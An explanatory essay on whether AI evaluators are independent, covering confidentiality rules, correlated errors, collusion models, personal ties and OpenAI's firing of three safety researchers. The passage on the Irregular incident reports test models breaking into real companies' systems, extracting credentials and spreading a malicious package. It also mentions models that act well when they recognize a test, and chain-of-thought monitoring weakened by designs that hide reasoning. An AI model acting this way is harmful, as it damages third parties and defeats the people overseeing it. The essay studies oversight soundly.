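An honest evaluator may have to keep much of its information confidential. In February 2026, METR described rules that sort information into six levels, from public to siloed inside the organization. They cover its relationships with developers, policy work and funding, as well as its access to unreleased models. METR refers to each unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers on that evaluation can see what the model writes. Other METR staff therefore can't check the evaluation while it is under way.

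METR staff may not base comments about developers on non-public information. They may compare two models' published results, but METR asks them to avoid sweeping claims outside official communication, such as that no developer has a model capable of a certain task. It also warns them against confirming that they lack access to something, because a listener could work out by elimination what they do have access to. New employees practice on live mock questions.

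Suppose another evaluator publishes a reassuring report on a model that METR is testing privately, and METR's own results look worse. Under these rules, a METR researcher asked about the report at a conference couldn't say that it was wrong or why. The researcher would give much the same answer if METR had found nothing or had never seen the model. METR wrote the rules to protect developers' secrets, and the published excerpts don't mention criticism of other evaluators, but it is hard to dispute a report on a model without commenting on the model.

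Silence due to confidentiality should end when the information is no longer secret. If evaluators had serious private doubts about a report and still don't raise them once they can test the released model, the contract no longer explains their silence. An evaluator can also use confidentiality as an excuse to avoid embarrassing a friend. It can decline to comment and cite its agreement with the developer, and only someone entitled to read both the agreement and the evidence could tell that it was allowed to say more.

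Lack of access is a weaker excuse for not criticizing some reports. In a LessWrong post, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research distinguishes reports that state all the facts behind their conclusions from reports that don't. He calls relying on unstated facts "evidence-laundering" but does not mean this as a criticism, since it lets an evaluator draw on trade secrets without publishing them. By his classification, METR and the UK institute withhold some of their own information when they report capability tests, while an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that its model was unable to scheme relied on no unstated facts. Any competent peer could have criticized that review without access to DeepMind, so reviews like it are the best place to look for leniency.

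### Shared error

If two evaluators miss the same fault, they will honestly agree. How often this happens depends on how good they are at finding faults and how similar they are.

Let each evaluator miss a given fault with probability p. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability p². The correlation r measures how far their misses go together, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when both evaluators always miss the same faults. Statisticians define r as the covariance of the two misses divided by the variance of one. The covariance is the probability that both miss, minus p², and the variance of a yes-or-no event is p(1 − p). Rearranging gives:

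P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

If two evaluators each miss 20% of faults (p = 0.2) and their misses are independent, both miss the same fault 4% of the time. A correlation of r = 0.5 between their misses adds 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points, for a total of 12%. Two evaluators with correlated misses therefore let through three times as many faults as two equally skilled evaluators whose misses are independent.

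| Correlation r | Both miss | Exactly one misses | Both find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 32% | 64% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 24% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 16% | 72% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 80% |

Correlation also makes the evaluators look better than they are. Suppose that a system has 100 faults. At r = 0.5, each evaluator finds 80, and 72 of these are the same, so together they find 88 different faults. Someone who sees only the two lists might estimate the total with a standard method that assumes independence, multiplying the lengths of the two lists and dividing by the overlap. This gives 80 × 80 / 72, or about 89 faults, which suggests that only one is left when there are actually 12. Because the evaluators looked in the same places, their lists overlap heavily, and the estimate treats that overlap as evidence that they have found nearly everything.

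Hiring more evaluators of the same kind helps surprisingly little. Suppose each evaluator misses 20% of faults, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses. That correlation could arise if the whole field thinks alike about half of all faults, so that everyone finds them or everyone misses them. Adding a third evaluator then cuts the joint miss rate from 12% to 10.4%, and no number of further evaluators can bring it below 10%. A weaker second evaluator with different habits would help more. If it missed 30% of faults, but independently of the first evaluator, the two together would miss only 6%.

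Nobody has published an estimate of r for AI evaluators, but several of their practices could raise it. They may use the same benchmarks, or use the same AI model to review transcripts too long for people to read. Evaluators that review a developer's safety case rely largely on information the developer supplied, so an error in that information can mislead all of them. Shlegeris expects outsiders to independently establish only a small part of the facts relevant to risk. The model being tested can also cause shared error. If it behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, every evaluator whose tests it recognizes will miss the same bad behavior.

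*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) named limited diversity and independence among evaluators as weaknesses of the field. It listed six outside evaluators publicly known in September 2023. Three of them studied deception, and those working with the leading developers appeared to focus exclusively on extreme risks, neglecting other harms to society. The overlap on deception allowed one group to catch another's mistakes, but nobody on the list could have caught a mistake about a risk that all six left out. The field has grown a great deal since, so the list is better evidence of where evaluators' habits come from than of how diverse evaluators are now.

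### One supplier, four developers

An incident at the testing company Irregular in 2026 showed how one mistake can affect several developers at once. Irregular simulates cyberattacks to test how well unreleased models can hack. In one exercise, described in Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a model had to help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company but didn't notice that it matched a little-known real domain. The test environment also had internet access when it should not have.

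The model's instructions gave the target's name and its addresses inside the simulation. In the vast majority of runs, the models attacked only the simulated company. In a handful, they attacked the real one, and some of those models exploited vulnerabilities, extracted credentials and reached a production database. Irregular says this happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run. Irregular had trouble distinguishing these attacks in its monitoring because models in a hacking test are supposed to behave like attackers.

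The public learned of this one developer at a time, starting with Anthropic on July 30. A week later, *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reported that a Meta model had exploited a third party's security flaw during an evaluation. Google confirmed only in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular then said the breaches at all four developers were part of the same issue and that it had told the developers in late July.

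This case involved a fault in the test and only one evaluator, Irregular, rather than two evaluators missing the same thing, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose any one team has a 1% chance of building a test with this fault. If four developers used four separately built tests, the chance that all four tests had the fault would be one in 100 million. If all four developers used the same test, the chance that the fault affected all of them would be one in 100.

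People who counted announcements could easily have drawn the wrong lesson. Constantin argues that if four laboratories had lost control of four models, the lesson would be about what models can do, but a single misconfigured environment is a problem of supplier management. Irregular likewise sees nothing notable about any particular model in the main incident, since the real company lacked common protections and most frontier models could easily have attacked it.

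But "one issue" can also understate what happened. Anthropic searched 141,006 cybersecurity runs and found three incidents, involving six runs and three organizations, according to Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). The incidents differed considerably. In one, Claude uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 real systems ran it. In another, a research model scanned about 9,000 internet-facing systems before breaking into one company's application. Google's three cases also varied. Gemini guessed a password in one and found login details in public code in the other two, according to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, a Romanian report of a Guardian story. Google said that the model stopped each time it identified the company as real.

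Irregular's own report, which Blaze Media dates to August 14, gives no total. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused the company of using ambiguous language to make several compromises sound like one. His criticism of the wording is fair, because "the same underlying issue" covers several break-ins by different routes, even though the developers shared a cause in the unintended internet access.

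The episode also bears on how to interpret silence. On August 7, Irregular declined to say whether any other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). It later said it had already told Google by then, and that it had timed its report to respect its customers' disclosure processes. The report's summary mentions "all relevant customers", but a later passage refers to "some of the relevant parties". Google did not speak publicly until five weeks after the date Blaze Media gives. It said it had seen no need for an announcement because the models did no damage.

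A supplier's duty to its clients could explain all of this, but so could a wish to limit embarrassment, which Irregular and Google would both have had. Both say the affected companies were notified, and no published evidence shows an agreement to hide the incidents from the public. On August 7, an outsider could not have told discretion from concealment, and would have been wrong to take Irregular's refusal to answer as a sign that there were no more cases.

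### Explicit bargains

Economists have studied for decades how an organization can stop an inspector from taking bribes to stay silent. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1986) models the problem with three parties. A principal, such as the owner of a company, wants information about an agent who works for it but cannot observe the agent directly, so it hires a supervisor. The supervisor sometimes obtains evidence, which it can hide but cannot invent.

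In AI evaluation, the public is the principal, the developer is the agent and the evaluator is the supervisor. The model also fits one evaluator reviewing another's report, with the report's author as the agent.

The principal first decides what to pay for each possible report. The supervisor and the agent then learn whether there is damaging evidence. If there is, they can make a secret deal in which the agent pays the supervisor to report that it found nothing. The principal sees only the reports and pays accordingly.

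Let concealment be worth D to the agent, who will then offer anything up to D. In the 1986 version, the supervisor receives the whole payment. Later versions, including Tirole's own, allow for losses on the way, so that the supervisor ends up with only a fraction k of its value. The best possible bribe is then worth kD to the supervisor. Honesty pays only if the supervisor earns at least that much more for reporting the evidence than for claiming to have none:

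reward for reporting ≥ kD

Suppose hiding a fault saves a developer $1 million by avoiding a delay. The reward must then be at least $600,000 if k is 0.6, or $900,000 if k is 0.9.

A side payment loses value, which lowers k, because the parties have to hide it and cannot enforce it. No court will make a developer pay for a suppressed finding, so the evaluator risks never being paid, while the developer risks that the evaluator will take the money and disclose the finding anyway, or demand more. Cash also leaves records, and disguising it as a consulting contract adds a cost.

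Trust removes much of the loss, because two people who have known each other for ten years and expect to know each other for another ten can rely on a promise that neither could enforce in court. Favors such as a job recommendation, an invitation to join a grant or a kind word to a donor leave no record of a suspicious transfer, and people often do them for honest reasons. A favor can also benefit the recipient far more than it burdens the giver. A recommendation might take an hour to write and change someone's career. k can then exceed 1, which makes the reward needed to keep the supervisor honest larger than the whole value of the secret.

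Friendship therefore makes a corrupt bargain easier to arrange, but it doesn't make anyone more likely to want one. If D is zero because there is nothing to hide, k doesn't matter.

The principal can also make concealment less valuable. If a damaging finding led to a two-week repair instead of a canceled release, D would fall, and the necessary reward would fall with it. A back-check, in which someone repeats part of the supervisor's work, would also help by making the bribe riskier to accept.

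Tirole's main remedy, paying supervisors for evidence, fits AI evaluation poorly. A supervisor paid mostly for findings has an uncertain income. A large firm can average this out over many jobs, but a small nonprofit could go a year without a finding and run out of money, so it would demand extra pay to accept the risk. Paying for findings is also safe only if the supervisor cannot invent them, and a bonus for finding scheming could sway how an evaluator reads an ambiguous transcript.

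Evaluators' own rules against results-based pay prevent this problem but also rule out the cash reward that Tirole's model requires. An AI evaluator's reward for reporting bad news must therefore come from elsewhere, such as its reputation, its donors or its belief in the work. No published evidence shows that anyone has offered an AI evaluator a secret deal, which may mean that these rewards are sufficient or that nobody has looked hard enough.

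### Mutual leniency

Two evaluators that review each other's work can collude without secret payments by being lenient with each other. According to *Non Monetary Collusion* (2025), which examines a simple hierarchy, a superior and a subordinate have no favors to exchange as long as only the superior reports on the subordinate. Once the subordinate's information about the superior counts as well, each can go easy on the other. The organization may then do better to ignore some of what it could learn.

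Laffont and Meleu (1997), in *Reciprocal Supervision, Collusion and Organizational Design*, reached a related result for two agents who supervise each other. The better informed the agents are about each other, the worse off their principal may be. The principal may gain by dropping one of the two checks or having a third party supervise instead. A third party has no work of its own that the agents could review leniently in return, which is a strong argument for an oversight body that does not evaluate AI systems itself.

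Mutual leniency can last without a contract because each evaluator has something to lose by ending it. A simple game shows when that loss is large enough to sustain leniency. In every round, two evaluators each publish a report, and each finds a flaw in the other's. An evaluator that publishes its criticism gains g, perhaps in attention or a reputation for rigor, and the evaluator it criticizes loses c. Suppose c is greater than g, so that when both criticize, both end the round worse off than if they had kept quiet.

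Each evaluator values a payoff in the next round at d times the same payoff now, with d between 0 and 1. A low d means the evaluator is impatient or doubts that the two will meet again. Finally, suppose retaliation is permanent. Both evaluators stay quiet until one criticizes, and after that both criticize in every round.

An evaluator that keeps quiet gets 0 in every round. If it breaks the silence, it gets g now and loses c − g in every round afterwards. The later rounds carry weights of d, d², d³ and so on, which add up to d/(1 − d). Staying quiet is at least as good if:

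g ≤ (c − g) × d/(1 − d)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives g − gd ≤ cd − gd. The term gd cancels, which leaves g ≤ cd, or:

d ≥ g/c

With g = 2 and c = 5, leniency can last if d is at least 0.4. Over the whole game, an evaluator that breaks the silence gains about 0.7 if d is 0.3 but loses 10 if d is 0.8. A perfectly patient evaluator would have enough reason to keep quiet even with only a 40% chance of meeting the other again. That chance is probably much higher in a field of a few dozen organizations that publish several times a year, although nobody knows the true values of g and c.

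Rewards for finding errors raise g. If a funder or an oversight body adds a reward of 2 for each confirmed error, g becomes 4, and leniency lasts only if d is at least 0.8. A reward of 3 makes g equal to c. Leniency would then last only if the evaluators valued the next round as much as the present one, and in practice they value it slightly less. If the reward is above 3, an evaluator gains from criticism even if the other retaliates forever.

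| Situation | g | c | Leniency needs d of at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Reward of 2 for a confirmed error | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Reward of 3 for a confirmed error | 5 | 5 | 1 (it breaks down) |
| Criticism does half as much harm | 2 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Retaliation lasts one round | 2 | 5 | 0.67 |

Making criticism less damaging works as well as rewarding it. If readers treated a published correction as a normal event, the harm to the evaluator criticized (c) might fall by half, and the threat of retaliation would deter critics much less. Rewards encourage evaluators to fill their reviews with trivial objections, a problem this approach avoids. Paying only for errors that a third party confirms would help, but would require someone to check each reported error.

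Permanent retaliation is an extreme assumption, since colleagues make up after quarrels. If the two evaluators criticize each other for only one round before returning to silence, the one that broke the silence gains g, then loses c − g once. Leniency then lasts only if d is at least g/(c − g), or about 0.67 in the example. Forgiving evaluators are therefore more likely to criticize each other than those that hold grudges.

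The condition shows only that leniency can last once it has begun. If both evaluators expect criticism in every round, neither gains by being the only one to hold back, so open criticism is stable too. Because both outcomes are equally rational, early habits matter. Martimort (1997), in *A Theory of Bureaucratization Based on Reciprocity and Collusive Behavior*, modeled an organization whose members keep exchanging favors without outside enforcement, and found that such collusion becomes harder to prevent over time. AI evaluators are only now settling how they treat one another, so rewarding criticism today would probably achieve more than rewarding it after ten years of leniency.

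An obvious remedy is to pair each evaluator with a different reviewer every year, which should lower d because the two would be less likely to meet again. Moving people between organizations may have the opposite effect. *Management Rotation as a Mechanism to Support Favor Exchanges in Organizations* (Argyres and Zanarone, 2026) models managers who trade favors between a company's divisions. In the model, regular rotation supported the exchange better than fixed posts when the managers were moderately patient and one division needed more favors than the other. A company benefits from this because it wants its divisions to help each other, but an evaluator who expects to work for a rival next year may be more careful not to offend it.

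### Where evaluators may not fit these models

In the game, each player knows that the other has found a flaw and chosen not to mention it. Real evaluators often can't tell whether a colleague spared them or just didn't notice. They also don't know how hard it was for the colleague to stay silent, which is easy about a mislabeled chart but hard about a missed danger. *Favor Exchange with Private Costs* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2024) studies this second kind of uncertainty in a laboratory experiment where two players repeatedly decide whether to do each other a favor. The favor costs the giver either a little or a lot, and only the giver knows which. A player may therefore have a good reason to refuse, and permanent retaliation would punish those who did. An evaluator in the same position might forgive criticism of a serious error but resent criticism of a small one.

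Two evaluators that go easy on each other also can't stop others from criticizing them. Journalists, academics and small research groups criticize evaluators without expecting a review in return, as Von Arx did over the terms of OpenAI's embedded program, though redactions limit what these critics can check. Some evaluators also depend less on developers than others do. Shlegeris says that Redwood would regret losing its official relationships with developers but would survive, because it doesn't rely on them much. Even an evaluator that independent of developers might want to stay on good terms with its peers.

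In Tirole's model, the principal sets the supervisor's pay before the work begins. The public cannot do this for AI evaluators, because the developer or a donor usually sets their pay and readers have no contract with them. The model is therefore more useful for working out what a government or common fund would need to offer evaluators than for describing their current arrangements.

Both models also leave out what many evaluators say they care about most. People who joined the field because they fear an AI catastrophe may want to expose a missed danger even if they lose money and friends by doing so. In the game, this desire adds to g just as a cash reward would. With the payoffs in the example, leniency breaks down without any outside reward if exposing the danger is worth 3 or more to an evaluator. For Tirole's supervisor, the desire would replace some or all of the payment for reporting.

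But a mission can also give evaluators a reason to stay quiet. An evaluator may believe that a public quarrel would discredit independent testing just when governments are deciding whether to require it. It may then raise another evaluator's error privately and accept a correction without telling readers, sincerely believing that this makes AI safer. Evaluators with the same fears may also be slow to question one another's alarming results, because those results match what they already believe.

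## Personal and professional ties among AI evaluators

The field of AI evaluation has a few dozen organizations, and many evaluators already know each other when they read one another's reports. They have often worked for the same companies, used the same offices or applied to the same foundations. Ties to developers could make evaluators more lenient toward the companies they test, and ties among evaluators could weaken their scrutiny of one another's work.

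### Shared offices and close relationships

METR has disclosed two informal ties with developers' staff: a shared workplace (the research center Constellation in Berkeley, California) and close personal relationships. Neither tie is evidence that METR softened a report.

A shared office mainly affects how evaluators treat one another. If a researcher finds a serious mistake in a draft by someone in the same office, she can mention it over lunch, and the author can fix it that afternoon. But if the report is already out, the two may settle the matter privately while readers go on relying on the uncorrected version. Public criticism is also more awkward when the critic has to keep seeing the author at work. In the leniency game, this lowers g, the gain from criticizing.

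People who hear about each other's methods every day are also likely to copy them, including any blind spots. This makes them more likely to make the same mistakes, even if nobody is trying to protect anybody.

Sharing a building with developers' staff can also affect how evaluators deal with them. An engineer might explain over coffee why an odd result is harmless, and an evaluator might accept this without asking for the evidence she would demand from a stranger.

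A close relationship with a developer's employee is a more direct conflict of interest. A damaging report could prevent a friend's promotion or reduce the value of a partner's shares. Rules that cover only an evaluator's own shares would not apply to a partner's, and no financial rule covers friendship. Readers of a general disclosure learn that such relationships exist within an organization, but not whether the people involved worked on a particular report. Evaluators could provide most of that missing information without naming anyone by stating in each report whether any of its authors have close relationships with employees of the company under review.

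### Changing jobs

Past employment is easier to document than friendship, although organizations differ in how much they publish. The UK AI Security Institute's website describes its leaders' earlier jobs. METR names its technical staff but does not list their previous employers, so readers have to look up each person to learn who has worked for a company METR evaluates.

The moves in the table below are all public. Ryan Greenblatt's appears in a Wall Street Journal report, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Critics of the field have drawn attention to several others.

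| Person | Earlier | Later | Relation affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beth Barnes | OpenAI | Founder of METR | Evaluator and developer |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | Chief technology officer, UK AI Security Institute | Evaluator and developer |
| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Chief scientist, UK AI Security Institute | Evaluator and developer |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI | Head of AI safety, US AI Safety Institute | Evaluator and developer |
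| Tomek Korbak | UK AI Security Institute | OpenAI | Evaluator and developer |
| Mikita Balesni | Apollo Research | OpenAI | Evaluator and developer |
| Two co-founders of Apollo | Apollo Research | Goodfire | Two evaluators |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Redwood Research | METR | Two evaluators |
| Holden Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety | Anthropic | Funder and developer |

People who move from a developer to an evaluator bring knowledge that is hard to get any other way, such as which internal logs exist and which reassuring answers to distrust. They may also still have friends at the developer, feel loyal to it or own shares in it. They may be too willing to accept a practice because it was considered normal there. Some leave on bad terms, though, and may judge the developer more harshly than an outsider would.

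In the other direction, evaluators who hope to join a developer have a reason not to annoy it before they change jobs. The developer doesn't have to offer them anything, because they can see where former colleagues have gone. Nobody has shown that this influenced Korbak or Balesni, and both have been outspoken critics of their new employer.

Evaluators can become less independent of each other when people move between them. Greenblatt was Redwood's chief scientist when METR contracted him to help analyze the agents' logs from the Hugging Face attack, and METR has since hired him. If either organization later reviewed the other's research, some reviewers would be judging recent colleagues. Two of Apollo's founders left for Goodfire, and both organizations are assessing OpenAI from the inside. Their assignments there differ enough that neither is mainly a check on the other, but if OpenAI wanted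 a second opinion on one's findings, the other would be an awkward choice.

A cooling-off period would address some of these problems with little disruption, since someone who has just left OpenAI can still evaluate Google's models. It would be more disruptive for moves between evaluators, because few evaluators have access to unreleased models. Restricting what a new employee may review would make more sense than restricting whom an evaluator may hire.

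### Common funders

METR names many of its donors, including The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Some money comes from pooled funds, such as those of Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, and some is given on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Having many donors should make it easier for METR to survive the loss of any one of them, but the page listing them gives no amounts, so readers can't tell which one METR depends on most.

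METR also lists the UK AI Security Institute among its funders and describes it as a partner. The institute tests frontier models itself, so one evaluator is helping to fund another. If METR found a serious flaw in one of the institute's reports, publishing it could embarrass a funder and partner. The European AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI law, also pays METR under a small contract for technical advice. That tie matters less here because METR is advising a regulator rather than reviewing a fellow evaluator's tests.

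Two evaluators funded by the same foundation can become less willing to criticize each other, even if the foundation never asks them to hold back. Each may worry that a public dispute would make the foundation doubt the whole field or side with the other evaluator. Foundations also tend to choose applicants whose ideas about risk resemble their own. A foundation that thinks loss of control is the main danger may end up funding several groups that all look for scheming and none that looks for other problems, such as fraud. Those groups would then miss the same faults even if they had no contact with each other.

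Shared funders can also pay for checks that nobody else would commission. A foundation that supports two evaluators is well placed to ask one to repeat the other's work and to promise both that their grants won't depend on the outcome. But a donor that wanted to avoid embarrassment could fund every evaluator and never ask for such a check, so one can infer little from the number of shared grants alone.

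The number of evaluators that share funders is harder to establish than METR's long list might suggest. Critics point out that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, provided some of Apollo's initial funding and had earlier funded OpenAI. This connects an evaluator to a developer through a funder, but a grant made years ago gives the funder little control over either organization today. Measuring the overlap properly would require matching every evaluator's income against the main foundations' grant databases, including money that passes through pooled funds.

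### The critics' argument

Some campaigners who want governments to ban superintelligent AI consider these ties part of a larger failure. They argue that evaluators do more harm than good and that donors should stop supporting them.

The critics argue that finding a dangerous capability helps only if someone then has to act on it, and that no law requires anyone to. As far as they know, no outside evaluation has ever forced a company to delay or restrict a model. They also argue that testing has taken money and talent that could have gone into campaigning for such a law.

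They also argue that testing reverses the burden of proof. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, so companies should have to show that their research is safe before continuing. At present, companies continue until an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous. Evaluators themselves say that their tests cannot establish that a model is safe.

The critics also argue that evaluators are not independent. Developers decide who gets access, when and under what confidentiality terms. Evaluators' staff come from developers, have friends there and may hope to return. The critics think independence requires a different culture from the developers', so that evaluators notice different faults. It also requires separate social circles, so that evaluators don't have to justify a harsh report to friends, and separate career prospects, so that they can criticize a developer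 without losing their next job. The critics don't accuse any particular person of dishonesty, but they conclude from all this that evaluators' reports falsely reassure the public.

Other members of the AI safety community have disputed each premise. They reply that laws do exist, including the EU's AI Act, whose code of practice calls for outside evaluation of the most capable models, and state laws in California and New York. They also argue that legislators are more likely to require tests that somebody already knows how to run. One defender compared the situation to drug regulation in the United States, where manufacturers did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962, after decades of weaker rules and a public scandal. On this view, a stricter system could build on the early work that evaluators are doing now.

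The argument over personal ties was sharper. The same defender thought critics should judge evaluators by what they had done, and said he had publicly disagreed with roommates of his. He noted that financial regulators also hire from the industry they supervise, because few other people understand it. The critics answered that people hide bad conduct, whereas ties are hard to fake. A tie can be evidence of bias without proving it.

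How much an evaluator's friendships at the company it tests raise the likelihood that it is lenient depends on how common such friendships are among honest evaluators. Suppose that 10% of evaluators are lenient, and that 60% of lenient evaluators but only 20% of honest ones have friends at the company they test. Among 100 evaluators, six lenient and 18 honest ones would have such friends, so learning that an evaluator has them raises the chance of leniency from 10% to 25%. If 90% of lenient evaluators and 80% of honest ones had friends there, the counts would be nine and 72, and the chance would rise only to about 11%.

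These numbers are invented, but AI evaluation probably resembles the second case more than the first. When nearly everyone has a tie, having one is little help in deciding which evaluators to distrust. Ties can still affect the whole field. If everyone is a little slower to suspect a friend's company, comparing evaluators won't reveal it, because there is no group of strangers to compare them with.

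The critics' argument is therefore stronger when they describe the field than when they point to individuals. A tie is enough to establish a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that a report is wrong. The ties alone also don't justify the critics' conclusion that donors should abandon evaluation. If the field is too close-knit, donors could instead fund evaluators from outside it, which some commenters on the critics' argument said they would welcome.

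### The case for close ties

The usual defense of these ties is that there are too few experts for evaluators to avoid one another. Someone who has never worked on a frontier model may not know how training runs fail or where a developer might store evidence of a problem. Most people who know these things learned them at a developer, a government institute or one of a few nonprofits. An evaluator that refused to hire any of them would have fewer conflicts of interest but would probably miss more faults.

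The shortage of people with experience of frontier models justifies some ties better than others. It is a good reason to hire a former OpenAI engineer, but a much weaker reason to let her review the team she left last month, and it gives evaluators no reason to share an office. The shortage is also less severe for work that doesn't require this experience. Biologists can judge a biology test, and accountants or aviation inspectors know how to trace a reassuring claim back to its evidence.

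A second defense is that trust gets evaluators better information. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, it had the complete text, including the parts Anthropic later withheld from the public. Anthropic also shared a draft of its own internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR used this access to assess Anthropic's redactions, including their extent and whether the missing material was important. A company might refuse such access to an evaluator it didn't trust, and the public would then know less about the redactions.

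Trust can also help an evaluator persuade a company to change something, but readers need to see what changed. METR wrote two versions of its review of another Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research, as Anthropic prepared to revise that report. METR (2026) published both versions, with an appendix describing its process and how they differ. Readers can therefore check whether METR's opinion softened after its discussions with Anthropic and, if so, whether the promised changes justified that.

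Personal and professional ties have not kept METR from finding faults. According to its list of updates, its attempts to defeat the internal monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI both uncovered several new vulnerabilities, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest claims that evaluators are subordinate to developers. The attempts don't show whether METR was as tough as an evaluator without such ties would have been. Developers invited it to find weaknesses they could repair, and a company can more easily welcome a list of vulnerabilities than a verdict that it is behaving recklessly.

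### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. By their account, at least two of them were fired over contact with outside evaluators. All three had contributed to an influential 2025 paper on monitoring an AI model's chain of thought, the working notes that many models write before answering. The paper, which Balesni and Korbak led before they joined OpenAI, argued that developers should preserve these notes because they offer a rare view of how AI agents make decisions.

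That summer, staff at AI companies were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Greenblatt, then at Redwood, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorized him to speak with Greenblatt about it, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

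Korbak's contact with Greenblatt arose from the Hugging Face investigation. Hindustan Times reports that the scope of METR's work sometimes caused friction inside OpenAI. Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and made Korbak its main technical contact. He communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

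On September 1, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Pachocki called the report "confused". OpenAI opened a leak investigation within weeks. Its security staff asked the three researchers, among others, to come to meetings, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see his Signal chats. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear.

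About a week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same hour and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to October 1.

#### The researchers' account

Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was being fired because of how he communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think.

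Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had once needed access to the inbox for work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. In September, she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company didn't have a problem with the access itself, which leaves the reason for Wang's dismissal unclear.

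All three denied sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that, in the letter, published on October 8, they also denied being the source for The Information's article and said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Greenblatt denied leaking confidential information to the publication. METR and Redwood said they took confidentiality seriously, and METR declined NPR's request for comment on the firings.

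#### OpenAI's account

OpenAI said it had fired the researchers for violating "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and had never fired anyone for raising concerns. In its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company referred to a serious breach beyond anything described in the researchers' letter. It told NPR that the three had broken its rules more than once and that their misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

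OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled. As thezvi acknowledges, it may have legal or ethical reasons for keeping the details private, but without them outsiders can't check its account against the researchers'. Balesni's permission to speak with Greenblatt, for example, wouldn't necessarily have covered using a private app. OpenAI may also have enforced a genuine rule more strictly than it would have against employees who caused less trouble. The public evidence doesn't establish that the researchers leaked secrets or that OpenAI punished them for their views.

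OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. According to thezvi, Aschenbrenner said the company had told him exactly why it was firing him, which gave outsiders something specific to judge.

#### Later developments

The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and maintain open dialogue between its researchers and outside safety groups. It also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with those groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations. thezvi pointed out that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it meant it, and considered the quality of the new rules an important early test.

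Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on October 29. They asked him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They also asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the letter contained 11 sets of questions and gave a deadline of November 13.

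Korbak and Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. It didn't, and METR was among the embedded assessors the company announced in November.

### Informal contact as a source of bad news

The dismissals suggest that personal ties don't always make evaluators lenient. Korbak worked for a developer and argued for giving an evaluator more access. If he and Greenblatt trusted each other, that trust may have helped the investigation, which produced a report highly damaging to OpenAI. Researchers who are afraid to criticize their employer publicly may still do so to a few people they know well.

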